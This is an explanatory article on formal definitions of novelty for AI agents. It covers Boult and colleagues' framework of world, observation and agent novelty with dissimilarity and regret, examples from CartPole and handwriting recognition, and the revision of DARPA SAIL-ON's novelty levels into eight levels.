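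The perceptual operator *P* converts the world state into an observation, *x*ₜ = *P*(*w*ₜ). In CartPole it keeps only the four readings. For a robot with a camera, it includes the lens, the sensor and any software that processes the picture before the agent receives it. Boult and colleagues place all of this outside the agent. The agent cannot distinguish two world states that differ only in parts the operator does not process.

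The agent has an internal state *s*ₜ. A state recognition function takes the current observation and the previous internal state, and returns a new internal state and an action:

(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *f*ₜ(*x*ₜ, *s*ₜ₋₁)

A classifier's action is the label it reports. The agent's internal states may include a set *N* of states that it enters when it judges the world to be novel. *N* can be empty, in which case the agent cannot register a novelty. A transition function gives the next world state from the current one and the action, possibly with randomness. Boult and colleagues warn that the real world may also change in ways that nobody's assumptions cover.

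### The experience tensor

The experience tensor *E*ₜ = {*w*₁, …, *w*ₜ} records the world states the agent has met up to time *t*. Boult and colleagues stress that it lies outside the agent and is separate from the agent's memory. If a hotel robot loses its memory overnight, the guests it met the day before will look like strangers in the morning, but they are not new relative to the experience tensor, which still contains the previous day's world states.

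The record also contains complete world states, including the parts the agent could not observe. If a CartPole agent has played under a gravity of 11, its experience tensor contains that value, even if the agent never detected a difference from 9.8.

Later users of the framework have not always kept the record separate from the agent. In the handwriting paper, Prijatelj and colleagues treat the record as the agent's training set, plus indirect information from the data they used to set the agent's threshold. Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2022), in *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World*, keep separate records for the world, the observations and the agent. They allow the record of observations to be a buffer of limited size, so a forgotten state counts as novel when it returns. If the hotel robot's wiped memory is the record, states it has met before therefore count as novel again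 every morning.

### Dissimilarity and regret

The framework uses two functions to measure how different two states are. World dissimilarity, *D*w, compares world states directly. Observation dissimilarity, *D*o, also takes two world states but passes them through the perceptual operator before comparing them. Both return zero or a positive number, and both depend on the task, so two distinct states can have a dissimilarity of zero if their differences don't matter for the task. Each function has a threshold, *δ*w or *δ*o, above which a state counts as novel.

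Boult and colleagues avoid the word "distance" because human judgements of similarity do not obey the mathematical rules for distances. Their measure for CartPole is asymmetric, so the dissimilarity of world A from world B can differ from the dissimilarity of B from A.

For CartPole, Boult and colleagues compare what would happen next in two worlds, starting from the same readings and the same push, instead of taking the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. That distance depends on the units, so if a tester records the mass of the cart in grams rather than kilograms, the same change in mass looks a thousand times as large. It also ignores how much each number affects what happens next.

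Regret is the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best action. The framework has three versions of it:

- World regret, *R*w, judges the action against the true state of the world. Only an oracle, meaning someone with access to the truth, can calculate it.
- Observation regret, *R*o, judges the action against the best that an ideal agent could do with the same observations.
- Agent regret, *R*f, belongs to a particular agent, and can be higher than observation regret if the agent makes poor use of what it observes.

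For example, a poker player who folds a hand that would have won has world regret, but no observation regret if folding was the right decision given the visible cards. An agent that learns how the hand turned out may therefore estimate regret where there should be none.

### The three definitions

A world state *w*′ is a **world novelty** for an agent at time *t* if

min *D*w(*w*, *w*′) > *δ*w, taken over all *w* in *E*ₜ₋₁

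In words, the state must differ by more than the threshold from every state in the experience tensor. Suppose an agent has played CartPole under gravities of 9.8 and 10.2, and the tester measures dissimilarity as the difference in gravity. A state with a gravity of 11 has a dissimilarity of 1.2 from the first and 0.8 from the second, so the minimum is 0.8. The new state is therefore a world novelty if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 1.

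In the preprint, Boult and colleagues took the minimum dissimilarity over *E*ₜ, which includes the current state. Since a state should have zero dissimilarity to itself, the current state could never be novel. The conference version fixes this by taking the minimum over *E*ₜ₋₁.

A world state *w*′ is an **observation novelty** if

min *D*o(*w*, *w*′) > *δ*o, taken over all *w* in *E*ₜ₋₁

Observation novelty applies the same test after the perceptual operator has reduced each state to what the agent could observe. The operator may have changed since the earlier observations, so even a static scene can produce an observation novelty. Boult and colleagues give the example of a transmission glitch that corrupts the picture of a scene the agent has already viewed.

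Whether stronger gravity in CartPole is an observation novelty depends on the function *D*o. If *D*o compares only the four current readings, stronger gravity does not count, because gravity cannot be inferred from them. Boult and colleagues chose a measure that compares what happens after a push, so stronger gravity can count.

An observation *x* is an **agent novelty** if

*f*ₜ(*x*) = *N*

Boult and colleagues explain that the agent either cannot map *x* to any of its internal states or maps it to a special state for novel inputs. The formula does not quite express this. Elsewhere in the framework, *f*ₜ takes two inputs and returns a state and an action, but here it takes one input and its output equals a whole set of states. In a consistent version, *x*ₜ is an agent novelty if *s*ₜ ∈ *N*, where *s*ₜ is the internal state that *f*ₜ returns. Boult and colleagues use this condition when they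 introduce *N*.

Under the corrected formula, the same observation can be novel to an agent in one internal state and not in another. The formula does not cover an input that the agent cannot map to any state, because *f*ₜ returns a state for every input. A program that crashes on a strange input fits the definition only if the designer counts the crash as one of the states in *N*.

Something is an agent novelty if the agent judges it to be novel, whether or not the agent is right. If the digit reader takes an 8 for a 3, the 8 is not an agent novelty, and if a faulty detector raises alarms at random, each alarm marks one. Unlike the definitions of world and observation novelty, this one uses neither the experience tensor nor a threshold. In their paper on human activity, Prijatelj and colleagues remove this difference by giving the world, the observations and the agent each a set of states,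 a dissimilarity measure, a regret measure, a record of experience and a transition function. An agent novelty is then an internal state of the agent that differs enough from its earlier ones.

### Six subtypes

Boult and colleagues combine the three kinds of novelty with regret to define further types. The table's examples involve a robot lawnmower that uses a camera to avoid obstacles and stops to alert its owner when it cannot identify something.

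| Subtype | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | A world novelty that is also an observation novelty and an agent novelty | A paddling pool appears on the lawn, the camera shows it, and the mower stops and alerts the owner |
| Imperceptible | A world novelty that is not an observation novelty | The owner treats the lawn with a new chemical that leaves no visible trace |
| Faux | Not a world novelty, but an observation novelty or an agent novelty | A raindrop on the lens makes the familiar lawn look strange |
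| Ignored | A world novelty or an observation novelty, but not an agent novelty | A hedgehog appears, and the mower takes it for a tuft of grass |
| Managed | A world novelty that causes very little regret | The neighbours paint their fence orange, and the mower works as well as before |
| Nuisance | A novelty for which world regret and observation regret differ greatly | Someone has laid a cable just under the turf, and the mower cuts it |

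The subtypes overlap. The cable is a nuisance novelty, and it is also imperceptible because the lawn looks normal. Carrying on was the best action given the picture, so observation regret is zero while world regret is high. A nuisance novelty can also have high observation regret and low world regret. If a dry patch looks like a deep puddle and the mower drives through it, the action was bad given the picture but did no harm.

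Ignoring a novelty is not always a mistake. An agent that never adapts may still do well, as the CartPole agent does when gravity increases.

The meaning of "nuisance" has shifted in later work. In their paper on human activity, Prijatelj and colleagues apply the term to anything new but irrelevant to the task, such as a dancer's shirt in a colour new to the system. Chadwick and colleagues suggest that their 51 km missile might be a nuisance novelty because it would probably not affect the agent. Under the framework's definitions, a novelty that causes neither kind of regret is managed, and a new shirt is a nuisance only if it makes the two regrets disagree.

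Boult and colleagues predict that novelties are harder to handle when world dissimilarity and observation dissimilarity disagree. The two can disagree when something the agent cannot observe changes, or when the creators of an image dataset assign only one label to a picture that could have many. Boult and colleagues expect particular difficulty if that label refers to a small part of the picture.

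### How the framework combines novelty with regret

Boult and colleagues' grid has 32 cells. Each of the three kinds of novelty is either present or absent, which gives eight combinations. World regret and observation regret can each be high or low, which divides each combination into four cells. The table shows their labels for the cases where both regrets are high.

| World novelty | Observation novelty | Agent novelty | Label when both regrets are high |
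|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous with regret |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ignored |
| Yes | No | Yes | Imperceptible |
| Yes | No | No | Imperceptible ignored |
| No | Yes | Yes | Faux |
| No | Yes | No | Faux ignored |
| No | No | Yes | Faux |
| No | No | No | No novelty |

If one regret is high and the other low, they add "nuisance" to the label. If both are low, they add "managed", except in the bottom row, where the label stays "no novelty".

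Some labels conflict with the definitions. Boult and colleagues define managed novelty as a kind of world novelty, but their grid includes "managed faux", where there is no world novelty. It also includes "no novelty nuisance", although they define a nuisance as a novelty. The definition of managed novelty refers to agent regret, which does not appear in the grid.

The row with world novelty and agent novelty but no observation novelty is odd for another reason. Boult and colleagues label it imperceptible and say an agent cannot directly react to imperceptible novelties, yet here the agent has registered one. In the paper on human activity, Prijatelj and colleagues call this case unverifiable novelty. It occurs when the agent makes a lucky guess, or when its designers have given it knowledge that did not come through its sensors. The agent might confirm its guess later, for example by turning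 the camera.

They also divide faux novelty by its source. They have separate names for changes caused by a faulty sensor, such as a change of hue, that disturb the system and those that do not. A third name covers false alarms that originate in the system itself, such as treating a video of someone walking three dogs as a new activity. An engineer can use the division by source to decide whether to repair the sensor or the classifier.

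Regret can also be a misleading measure of harm. Because it compares an action with the best one available, it is zero when every action fails. Boult and colleagues note that if the sideways force in CartPole exceeds the force of the agent's push, the pole will fall whatever the agent does. The novelty badly lowers the agent's score, but it causes no regret and therefore counts as managed. Boult and colleagues describe low regret as a minimal effect on performance, which is true only if a good action exists.

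### What only an oracle can determine

Determining whether a state is a world novelty requires the experience tensor and the function *D*w, and Boult and colleagues accept that only an oracle has both. The agent also lacks the true *D*o, because it has to learn an approximation from data or rely on its programmer's rules, and agents rarely store everything they have observed. The agent itself therefore determines only agent novelty, and world and observation novelty are standards for judging it from outside.

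In a simulator, the tester can be the oracle. For recorded data, researchers usually rely on labels. For handwriting, Prijatelj and colleagues use the complete datasets as the oracle, so a writer is new if, according to the labels, they have not appeared before. In their work on human activity, they concede that the true world dissimilarity and world regret remain unknown, and that supervised learning only approximates them. Nobody has a complete record of the states a robot on a real street has met, although an engineer may be able to reconstruct part of it after an accident.

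The oracle also works from a fixed description of the world. If the designer's list of numbers for CartPole has no entry for a sideways force, two states that differ only in that force have identical descriptions and a dissimilarity of zero. The oracle would then miss the change that most affects the agent. Boult and colleagues caution against deciding in advance what matters to a task, because novel states may affect it unpredictably, but a designer cannot apply the definitions without making some such decisions.

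### The choice of dissimilarity and threshold

Whether a state counts as novel depends on the dissimilarity function and the threshold. A function that returns zero for every pair of states makes nothing novel. A function that returns 1 whenever any number differs, with a threshold of 0.5, makes nearly everything novel, including every new attempt at CartPole, because the starting positions are random. Neither choice is sensible, but both satisfy the formal requirements. The framework's advantage is that researchers have to state their choice, so others can dispute it. For example, two researchers who disagree about whether the 51 km missile is novel would find that one had set the threshold below 1 km and the other above it.

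Dissimilarity scores cannot be compared across domains, so a score of 3 in CartPole has no connection with a score of 3 in handwriting. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* adds that the framework does not assess how complex a domain is, which might have helped to relate scores from different domains.

It is also unclear how far dissimilarity should depend on the task. If it depended on nothing else, any change irrelevant to the task would score zero, and the lawnmower's orange fence would count as no novelty rather than a managed one. Boult and colleagues give an example with a second cart and pole that the agent cannot observe and that never affect the first. They class a change in the hidden pole as a managed, imperceptible novelty, so they must give it a positive world dissimilarity although it does not affect the task. The preprint allowed zero dissimilarity between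 states that are identical "in terms of the task". The conference version adds "and hidden variables", so a change in the hidden pole can have positive dissimilarity.

The definitions can also fail when changes are gradual or lasting. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and gravity rises by 0.4 between attempts. Each new value is within the threshold of the previous one, so no attempt is a world novelty, even after ten rises have brought gravity from 9.8 to 13.8.

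A sudden change that persists causes the opposite difficulty. After the agent's first step under the new gravity, that state enters the experience tensor. On the CartPole measure, two states from the same world have zero dissimilarity, so the novelty ends after that one step, which lasts a fiftieth of a second. A detector that needs 50 readings to notice the change would raise its alarm after the state had stopped being a world novelty, so the alarm would count as faux.

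A tester can solve both problems by stopping the record before the change begins. The conference version hints at this when it describes comparing a potentially novel world with "the experience of some non-novel worlds". But the tester must then decide which worlds are normal, and the formulas do not specify this.

### Changes to the rules

World novelty is a property of states, but many important novelties are changes in the rules that determine the next state. The definition covers stronger gravity only because Boult and colleagues include the constants in the state. If a designer includes only the four moving quantities, gravity belongs to the transition function instead, and a simple comparison of states will miss the change.

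For CartPole, this requires only a few extra numbers. For Senator's chess program, the designer would have to include the rules of chess in the state, along with some way to score how much a rook that moves like a bishop differs from an ordinary rook. For a rival player who changes strategy, the state would have to describe the strategy.

*NovGrid* (2022), which describes a simple grid world for testing how agents respond to novelty, summarises the framework's world novelties as changes in the objects and dynamics of the world, and in the agent's ability to affect it. The framework can represent these changes only if the designer has written them into the state, a condition that readers sometimes miss.

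### Where the agent begins

The distinction between imperceptible and ignored novelty depends on where the perceptual operator ends and the agent begins. Suppose a neural network reduces each camera picture to a short list of features that leaves out colour, and a familiar object then appears in a new colour. If the designer counts the network as part of the agent, the camera has captured the novelty and the agent has ignored it. If the designer counts the same network as part of the operator, the novelty is imperceptible.

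Researchers have drawn this line in different places. In the handwriting paper, Prijatelj and colleagues allow the operator to include feature extraction from the image. In the paper on human activity, the observations are normally the video frames, although Prijatelj and colleagues mention smart cameras that output a learned encoding.

Changes in the sensor raise a similar problem. In the preprint, Boult and colleagues let the perceptual operator vary with time, so a camera could fail while the world stayed the same, and the result was clearly a faux novelty. In the conference version, they store the sensor's condition in the world state, so a failing camera changes the world state, and the novelty is faux only if *D*w gives little weight to the sensor. The handwriting paper counts a change of sensor as a world novelty when the task is to recognise the overall appearance of a document, which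 is reasonable because the new sensor alters that appearance.

### The same novelty for two agents

Despite its name, world novelty is defined relative to an agent, through the experience tensor. A gravity of 11 is a world novelty for an agent that has experienced only 9.8, but not for one that has already played under 11. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, object that two agents cannot truly be compared on the same novelty unless their previous experiences are identical. They instead define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced.

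The objection is weaker in a simulator, where a tester can give two agents the same series of worlds. Their actions will lead them to different states, but this does not matter on the CartPole measure, because all states of one world have zero dissimilarity to each other. The objection is stronger for agents that start from a large pretrained model, since a tester may not know what was in the model's training data. For their benchmark on human activity, Prijatelj and colleagues ask developers to enter systems without prior knowledge, or at least to disclose it, so that testers can compare systems that started with similar knowledge.

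## The unified framework applied to CartPole, handwriting and other domains

Boult and colleagues tried their definitions on CartPole. Other researchers, many of them from the same working group, have since applied the framework to handwriting, images, text and games.

### Comparing two CartPole worlds

Suppose a tester wants to score how much world B differs from world A. Boult and colleagues take an agent that acts optimally in A and run it in B. At every step they take the four readings and the agent's push, then calculate the next four readings twice, once with A's hidden constants and once with B's. The dissimilarity is the squared gap between the two results, averaged over the steps and over random starting positions:

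*D*o(A, B) = average of (next readings under A − next readings under B)²

The score is the prediction error of an agent that still expects to be in world A. World dissimilarity applies the same calculation to complete states.

In a rough example that ignores the pole's weight, a push of 10 on a cart of mass 1 for 0.02 seconds adds 0.2 to the cart's velocity. A push of 12 in B adds 0.24. The gap is 0.04, and its square is 0.0016. The full calculation also adds the gaps in the other readings. A change in gravity usually scores lower because gravity cannot tip a pole that stands exactly upright. The two predictions differ only once the pole leans, and then only slightly.

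The measure needs an agent that is optimal in world A. Where nobody can build one, Boult and colleagues suggest using another reference agent, but the score then depends on which agent the tester picks. For CartPole, they count any change with a dissimilarity above zero as a novelty. By that standard, a rise in gravity from 9.8 to 9.8001 is both a world novelty and an observation novelty.

### An agent that keeps the wrong constants

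The agent in the study looks one step ahead and never updates its constants. It scores each push by the pole's lean plus 0.005 times the pole's angular velocity, and picks the push with the lower score. Boult and colleagues call it near-optimal rather than optimal because it ignores the cart's position and velocity, even though an attempt also ends if the cart strays too far.

They ran this agent in worlds whose push force, gravity, pole length or sideways force differed from the values in its simulation. As they expected, the dissimilarity, averaged over 20 random starting states, grew as the true push force or sideways force moved further from its simulated value.

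The agent's performance followed a different pattern. A wrong pole length was as harmless as a wrong value for gravity or push force. Performance fell only at the extremes, where the push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately tipped the pole past its permitted lean. By contrast, the loss from an unmodelled sideways force grew steadily with the size of the force.

The robustness probably depends on the agent choosing only between pushing left and right. If the pole is falling to the right, the cart should move right to get back under it, whether the push has a force of 8 or 12. An agent that could also choose how hard to push would presumably perform worse with a wrong value for the push force, so the result may not apply to all CartPole agents.

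The formula also gives almost the same dissimilarity score to a stronger push and a new sideways force, although only one of these changes harms the agent. Boult and colleagues do not discuss this. In the equations of motion, the agent's push and the sideways force add up to a total force on the cart. If the push rises from 10 to 12, the agent's assumed total is wrong by 2 at every step. If the push stays at 10 and a sideways force of 2 appears, the assumed total is again wrong by 2. The sign of the error can differ, but squaring removes it.

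### Regret in CartPole

Boult and colleagues calculate the regret of the old world's optimal agent in the new one, which can distinguish the two changes. If the regret is zero, a near-optimal agent can ignore the novelty, but if it is positive, the agent could improve by updating its constants. The conference version therefore classifies a change in push force as a managed novelty.

World regret and observation regret are equal in this version of CartPole because no hidden moving object interferes with the pole. Boult and colleagues suggest that the two could differ if an invisible pendulum occasionally hit the pole.

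The loss is 1 if the pole or the cart passes its limit "in the next time steps" and 0 otherwise, but Boult and colleagues do not specify how many steps this means. The number matters because a bad push can make a fall unavoidable long before the pole reaches 12 degrees. If the loss covers only the next step, the bad push causes no regret, and by the time the pole is about to pass the limit, it may be too late for either push to save it. They also report the average reward over whole attempts, which is easier to interpret.

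### Blind tests in three dimensions

Two years after the framework's first release, *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) described the original model as "a nice start" that was imprecise and ignored random variation. It also objected that the model had to compare each new state with every earlier one, which is computationally impractical, and gave no advice on choosing thresholds.

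In this version of CartPole, the cart moves on a flat floor in four directions while balls bounce around it. One team designed the novelties and ran the tests, and another built the agent without knowing what the novelties would be. The study has four types of novelty, each with its own dissimilarity functions: changes to the balls themselves, such as their number or size; to their actions, such as balls that aim at the cart; to relations; and to interactions, such as balls that coordinate.

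The agent detects novelty by comparing what it observes with normal values, so it needs no list of novelties. The builders ran 3,000 attempts in the ordinary world and recorded 64 quantities, including starting positions, speeds and errors in the agent's own predictions. They fitted a Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model rare extremes such as floods, to the most extreme values of each quantity. During a test, the agent calculates how improbable each new value is, combines the results over an attempt, and accumulates evidence over many attempts before it reports a change. This gives the framework a usable threshold and gives the agent its own dissimilarity function, which the original lacked.

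| Type of change | Trials in which the agent detected it | Trials in which the agent performed as well as normal |
|---|---|---|
| The balls themselves | 100% | 93% |
| The balls' actions | 100% | 46% |
| Relations | 3% | 99% |
| Interactions | 1% | 98% |

The agent raised no false alarms. A version of the detector that assumed bell-shaped distributions raised them in 28 per cent of trials with changed balls and 23 per cent of trials with changed actions.

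Boult and colleagues explain the misses by calling relation and interaction changes nuisance novelties. In this study, a change is a nuisance if the agent performs normally but world regret is significantly higher than usual. World regret depends partly on whether the agent reported the change, so a harmless change becomes a nuisance if the agent misses it. The claim that the agent found nearly all the non-nuisance novelties therefore means roughly that it found nearly all the harmful ones. That is still a useful result, especially since the agent also found many harmless changes to the balls.

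The builders had also misunderstood the kinds of novelty they were looking for. The four categories had names and formal symbols, but the builders still had to guess what they covered. They took "relations" to mean changes such as a tilted floor or altered friction, and "interactions" to mean collisions between the balls and the cart. After the tests they concluded that "interactions" probably meant how the balls behaved towards one another, which their detector could not capture because it pooled the measurements of all the balls.

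### New writers, pens and characters

In handwriting, unlike in CartPole, nobody can list everything that might change. Prijatelj and colleagues apply the framework to three tasks: transcribing a line of text, identifying its writer, and identifying the document's overall appearance, such as a clean scan or antique paper. What counts as a world novelty depends on the task. It is a new character, word or phrase for transcription, an unfamiliar hand for identifying the writer, and a new background or material for appearance. Familiar text in an unfamiliar hand can therefore be novel for identifying the writer but not for transcription. Some world novelties, such as a change in where documents are found, do not show in the image and are therefore imperceptible.

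Prijatelj and colleagues leave out the framework's actions and changing internal states because a system that only labels images does not need them. They suggest that a robot that turned pages and zoomed in on difficult passages would need both. The labeling system's only state is the label it predicts, so they treat agent novelty as equivalent to novelty in what the system perceives. This weakens the distinction between ignored and imperceptible novelty, which depends on judging the observation separately from the label.

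Their system uses a neural network to transcribe text and open-set classifiers for the other two tasks. On English and French handwriting, it transcribed 94.9 per cent of characters correctly and was right 96.6 per cent of the time about whether a line contained an unfamiliar character. These results are partly due to the training data, which included French accented letters labelled as unfamiliar. Many of the novelties in the test were therefore known unknowns.

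The results for unfamiliar writers are harder to interpret. With simple hand-designed features that record stroke directions, the system was right 65.2 per cent of the time when asked to name the writer or answer "new", and 87.5 per cent of the time when asked only whether the writer was new. With features from the transcription network, the scores were 70.6 and 43.8 per cent. A correct answer to the first question includes a correct answer to the second, so the second score should be at least as high. Presumably Prijatelj and colleagues calculated the two scores differently.

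In a larger experiment of about 55,000 tests, the system received a stream of lines that began with 50 familiar writers and later included altered lettering or unfamiliar writers, pens or backgrounds. The table compares the system with two separate neural networks that had no means of handling novelty.

| System | Lines | Characters transcribed correctly | Writer identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
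| Without novelty handling | Familiar | 85% | 99% |
| Without novelty handling | Novel | 47% | 24% |
| With novelty handling | Familiar | 82% | 72% |
| With novelty handling | Novel | 62% | 22% |

The system designed for novelty was much better at transcribing novel lines. It was no better at identifying the writers of novel lines and much worse at identifying those of familiar ones, so the ability to answer "new writer" may have reduced accuracy more than it improved it. The systems also differ in architecture and features, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that ability.

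The same novelty can fall into different subtypes depending on the task. When the experimenters inverted the brightness of handwritten letters, the system flagged only 33 per cent of the lines as novel. The correct writer was still among its top three guesses 94 per cent of the time, the same as for unaltered lines, but the share of characters transcribed correctly fell from 82 to 71 per cent. The novelty was therefore mostly ignored in both tasks but managed only in writer identification.

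### The 2024 book and later uses

The 2024 book by Boult and colleagues covers CartPole in two and three dimensions, image classification, handwriting, text, and Monopoly, where several players share the world. The chapters on these domains all go from definitions of dissimilarity and regret to experiments "validating predictions made by the developed theory". The theory for handwriting builds on the one for images, in which each sample is separate and the order of samples usually has no meaning.

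In the preface, the editors reject the belief that reinforcement learning or deep networks' ability to generalise will be enough to handle novelty. They cite the book's results "for the simplest of AI domains". The two-dimensional CartPole study only partly supports their view, since an agent that never learned coped with most of the changes.

Outside the working group, researchers have cited the framework more than they have built on it. *NovPhy* summarises it but bases its tests on the SAIL-ON hierarchy, because a list of categories helps a tester cover many kinds of novelty. Molineaux and colleagues define novelty as a difference between environments, but grant that definitions relative to an agent can identify how prepared it is for new challenges. More recently, Prijatelj and colleagues kept a compatible informal definition, "something that is unknown to another thing at a moment in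 time", and formalised it with set theory and information theory. They use it to work out how many observations an agent needs to identify a model, including one it did not know beforehand.

### Prediction or description

Boult and colleagues write that applying the theory to CartPole led to new predictions and that new experiments confirmed the insights, but they do not say which predictions they mean. They call it expected that dissimilarity grows with the error in the agent's constants, but this follows almost directly from measuring dissimilarity as a prediction error. The agent's robustness to wrong constants is more interesting, but it came as a surprise, and those changes could be classified as managed on the basis of regret only after the experiment had measured their effects.

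The CartPole experiment could not test the framework's one general prediction, which concerns disagreement between world and observation dissimilarity, because every change in the experiment showed up in the observations.

The results gave little support to the simpler expectation that smaller differences are harder to detect. In the three-dimensional study, the evaluators graded each type of change as easy, medium or hard, expecting smaller dissimilarity to make detection harder. For changes in the balls' actions, the agent needed on average 15.3 attempts to detect the easy novelties, 6.4 for the medium ones and 4.0 for the hard ones. Its performance fell further with each harder grade, so the grades matched the loss of performance better than the difficulty of detection. In the handwriting tests, Prijatelj and colleagues report that more extreme alterations were easier to detect, but their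 figures are mixed. The system flagged 100 per cent of lines with a large slant to the left and only 79 per cent with a large slant to the right, against 86 per cent with a small slant.

These failures are evidence against particular dissimilarity functions but not necessarily against the framework, which accepts almost any function a researcher chooses. For the same reason, a success would be only weak evidence for the framework. So far, researchers have mostly used it to describe results. This was useful in CartPole, where measuring difference and regret separately showed that the two do not always correspond. To test a theory built on the framework, researchers would have to fix its functions in advance, use them to rank a set of novelties by difficulty, and check the ranking on agents they had not yet run.

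## The novelty levels of DARPA's SAIL-ON programme

DARPA launched SAIL-ON partly to find out which kinds of novelty are hardest for AI systems. In its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA asked for "an accurate and accepted theory of novelty" that would include measures of difficulty. It published the call in March, a month after announcing the programme, with a provisional list of novelty levels for researchers to correct. The researchers' corrected list has eight levels, and they no longer claim that it ranks novelties by difficulty.

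### Generators, agents and evaluators

DARPA complained that researchers often tested their systems on novelties they had invented themselves, so SAIL-ON had some teams create the novelties and others build the agents. Each novelty team took one domain, such as a game, and wrote software to introduce novelties into it. DARPA planned to test each agent in several domains because it wanted techniques that did not depend on any one of them. A government team would check the results and apply the agents to a military problem.

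The novelties had to surprise both the agents and their developers. DARPA therefore preferred generators that produced unpredictable novelties to ones that picked from a large prepared set. A test would measure separately whether an agent identified a change and how well it acted afterwards. It would relate these results to how much the agent had seen since the change, such as the number of poker hands it had played since sevens became wild. Teams could request hints for their agent, such as the level of a coming change, but they had to explain how they would minimise this help.

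DARPA planned three phases of 18, 12 and 12 months, with a target start in October 2019. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page now lists the programme as complete.

### Whose assumptions?

The call for proposals defines novelty three times, each time as situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions. The definitions differ on whose assumptions these are. The background section mentions assumptions about agents, the environment and their interactions, without specifying who holds them. The programme description places them in "an agent's model of the external world". The next paragraph refers to assumptions about "the world", meaning a specified domain such as chess or a visual classifier for cars.

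One of Senator's examples is a chessboard that grows in mid-game. If novelty means violating the domain's assumptions, the larger board is novel for every chess program, because chess has 64 squares. If it means violating the assumptions in the agent's model, the larger board is novel only for a program that assumes a fixed size, and not for one that checks the size before every move.

Participants have quoted different versions. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* and *NovPhy* use the one about the agent's model. *Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain*, a set of Navy slides by Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues (2022), uses the one that does not specify the holder.

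Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, quote the version about the agent's model but also define a novelty themselves as any element of the environment that was absent from the agent's earlier training environments. If a CartPole agent has trained only under a gravity of 9.8 but its model allows anything from 8 to 12, a gravity of 11 is novel under this definition even though it violates no assumption. Holder, Langley, Loyall and colleagues (2025) cover both cases by describing open-world AI as dealing with sudden changes that violate design assumptions or fall outside the training data.

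### From nine varieties to eight levels

According to Langley, DARPA named nine varieties of novelty at a Proposers' Day for prospective teams in March 2019: object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. He describes their order as a tentative ranking and draws from it the testable hypothesis that agents will recover more easily from changes to object classes and attributes than from changes to interactions and capabilities.

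DARPA warned that its prototype might have missing, redundant or wrongly ordered levels, and might omit useful dimensions, such as whether a novelty is local or global and how often novelties occur. The teams that built generators had to deliver a revised version every six months. The Novelty Working Group took on the revision, and *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* credits the resulting list to 16 teams and three individuals, including Dietterich.

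The group kept relations, interactions and goals as levels. It merged object classes and object attributes into a single level for objects, and it stopped treating representations as a level. Instead, it treated classes, attributes and representations as three ways in which an element at any level can be new. The environment remained as level 6, though it was often called "rules". The group dropped context and added separate levels for agents and events.

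Langley's "capabilities" has no exact successor among the eight levels. The nearest is "actions", but that level covers only the behaviour of other agents in the world, while his category includes the capabilities of the agent under test. If the CartPole agent's own push becomes weaker, it is unclear which level applies. The programme's guidance to its teams, which Molineaux and colleagues reproduce, does not settle this. It defines the agents level as excluding the agent under test, which it calls the point-of-view agent, but adds that the level can sometimes include it.

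### The eight levels

The table condenses the definitions in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*. The phases come from Chadwick and colleagues. The examples involve a hypothetical robot that carries trays around a hotel.

| Group | Level | What is new | Phase | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | 1. Objects | Entities without a will of their own | 1 | A folding pushchair stands in the corridor |
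| Single entities | 2. Agents | Entities with a will of their own | 2 | A guest brings a dog |
| Single entities | 3. Actions | The behaviour of other agents | 2 | Guests start to wedge the fire doors open |
| Multiple entities | 4. Relations | Static properties of the relationships between entities | 2 | The ice machine now stands in front of the lift |
| Multiple entities | 5. Interactions | Dynamic properties of behaviour that affects several entities | 2 | The cleaners' trolleys start to travel in convoy |
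| Complex phenomena | 6. Rules, or environments | Constraints on every entity, or a change that may affect the whole space | 3 | Everyone must keep to the left, or the lights are dim on every floor |
| Complex phenomena | 7. Goals | The objectives of other agents | 3 | A porter starts trying to keep the robot out of the lift |
| Complex phenomena | 8. Events | Changes that no agent's deliberate action directly causes | 3 | A pipe bursts and floods a corridor |

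*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* justifies the three groups on the grounds that relations and interactions require several entities, and complex phenomena emerge from relations and interactions. A fire, for example, spreads from tree to tree because the trees stand close together, and an agent's goal becomes apparent from the series of interactions it pursues. The groups therefore run from simple elements to combinations of them, which is a sensible order for describing them but not necessarily their order of difficulty. Molineaux and colleagues reproduce this grouping in a table, but their text puts goals with single entities and events with relations and interactions, leaving only level 6 in the top group.

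The phases do not match the groups, since phase 2 combines two single-entity levels with both multiple-entity levels. Doctor and colleagues omit the phases from their version of the table. The phases are weak evidence about difficulty, because DARPA's call allowed teams to develop their agents' abilities in a different order.

### Rules or environments

Level 6 has two names, "environments" and "rules", and neither has clearly replaced the other. Molineaux and colleagues reproduce a version of the hierarchy from January 2022 that uses "environments", as does *NovPhy*. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, also from 2022, uses "rules", as do 2023 papers by Chadwick and colleagues and by Doctor and colleagues. Eric Kildebeck, of the University of Texas at Dallas, co-authored both the January 2022 version and papers that use "rules". In the Navy slides, one table has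 "rules" at level 6 and another has "environment" at level 8, where "events" should be.

The two versions of level 6 differ in definition as well as name. Under "rules", it covers constraints that affect all entities, such as the Monopoly rule that players cannot spend more money than they have. Under "environments", it covers a change that may affect the whole space and does not depend on any specific entity, including a wind that blows in only part of the space. Stronger gravity in CartPole fits both definitions fairly well. The local wind hardly counts as a constraint on all entities, and it is a stretch to call Monopoly's spending limit an element of a space.

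### Class, attribute or representation

In the 2022 and 2023 papers that use "rules", every definition begins with "new classes, attributes, or representations". *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* explains this wording by saying that every element of an open world must have characteristic attributes and some representation. For the hotel robot, a new kind of tray would be a new class, and a familiar tray made of a heavier material would have a new attribute. If the kitchen changed the code it uses to identify that tray to the robot, the tray would have a new representation.

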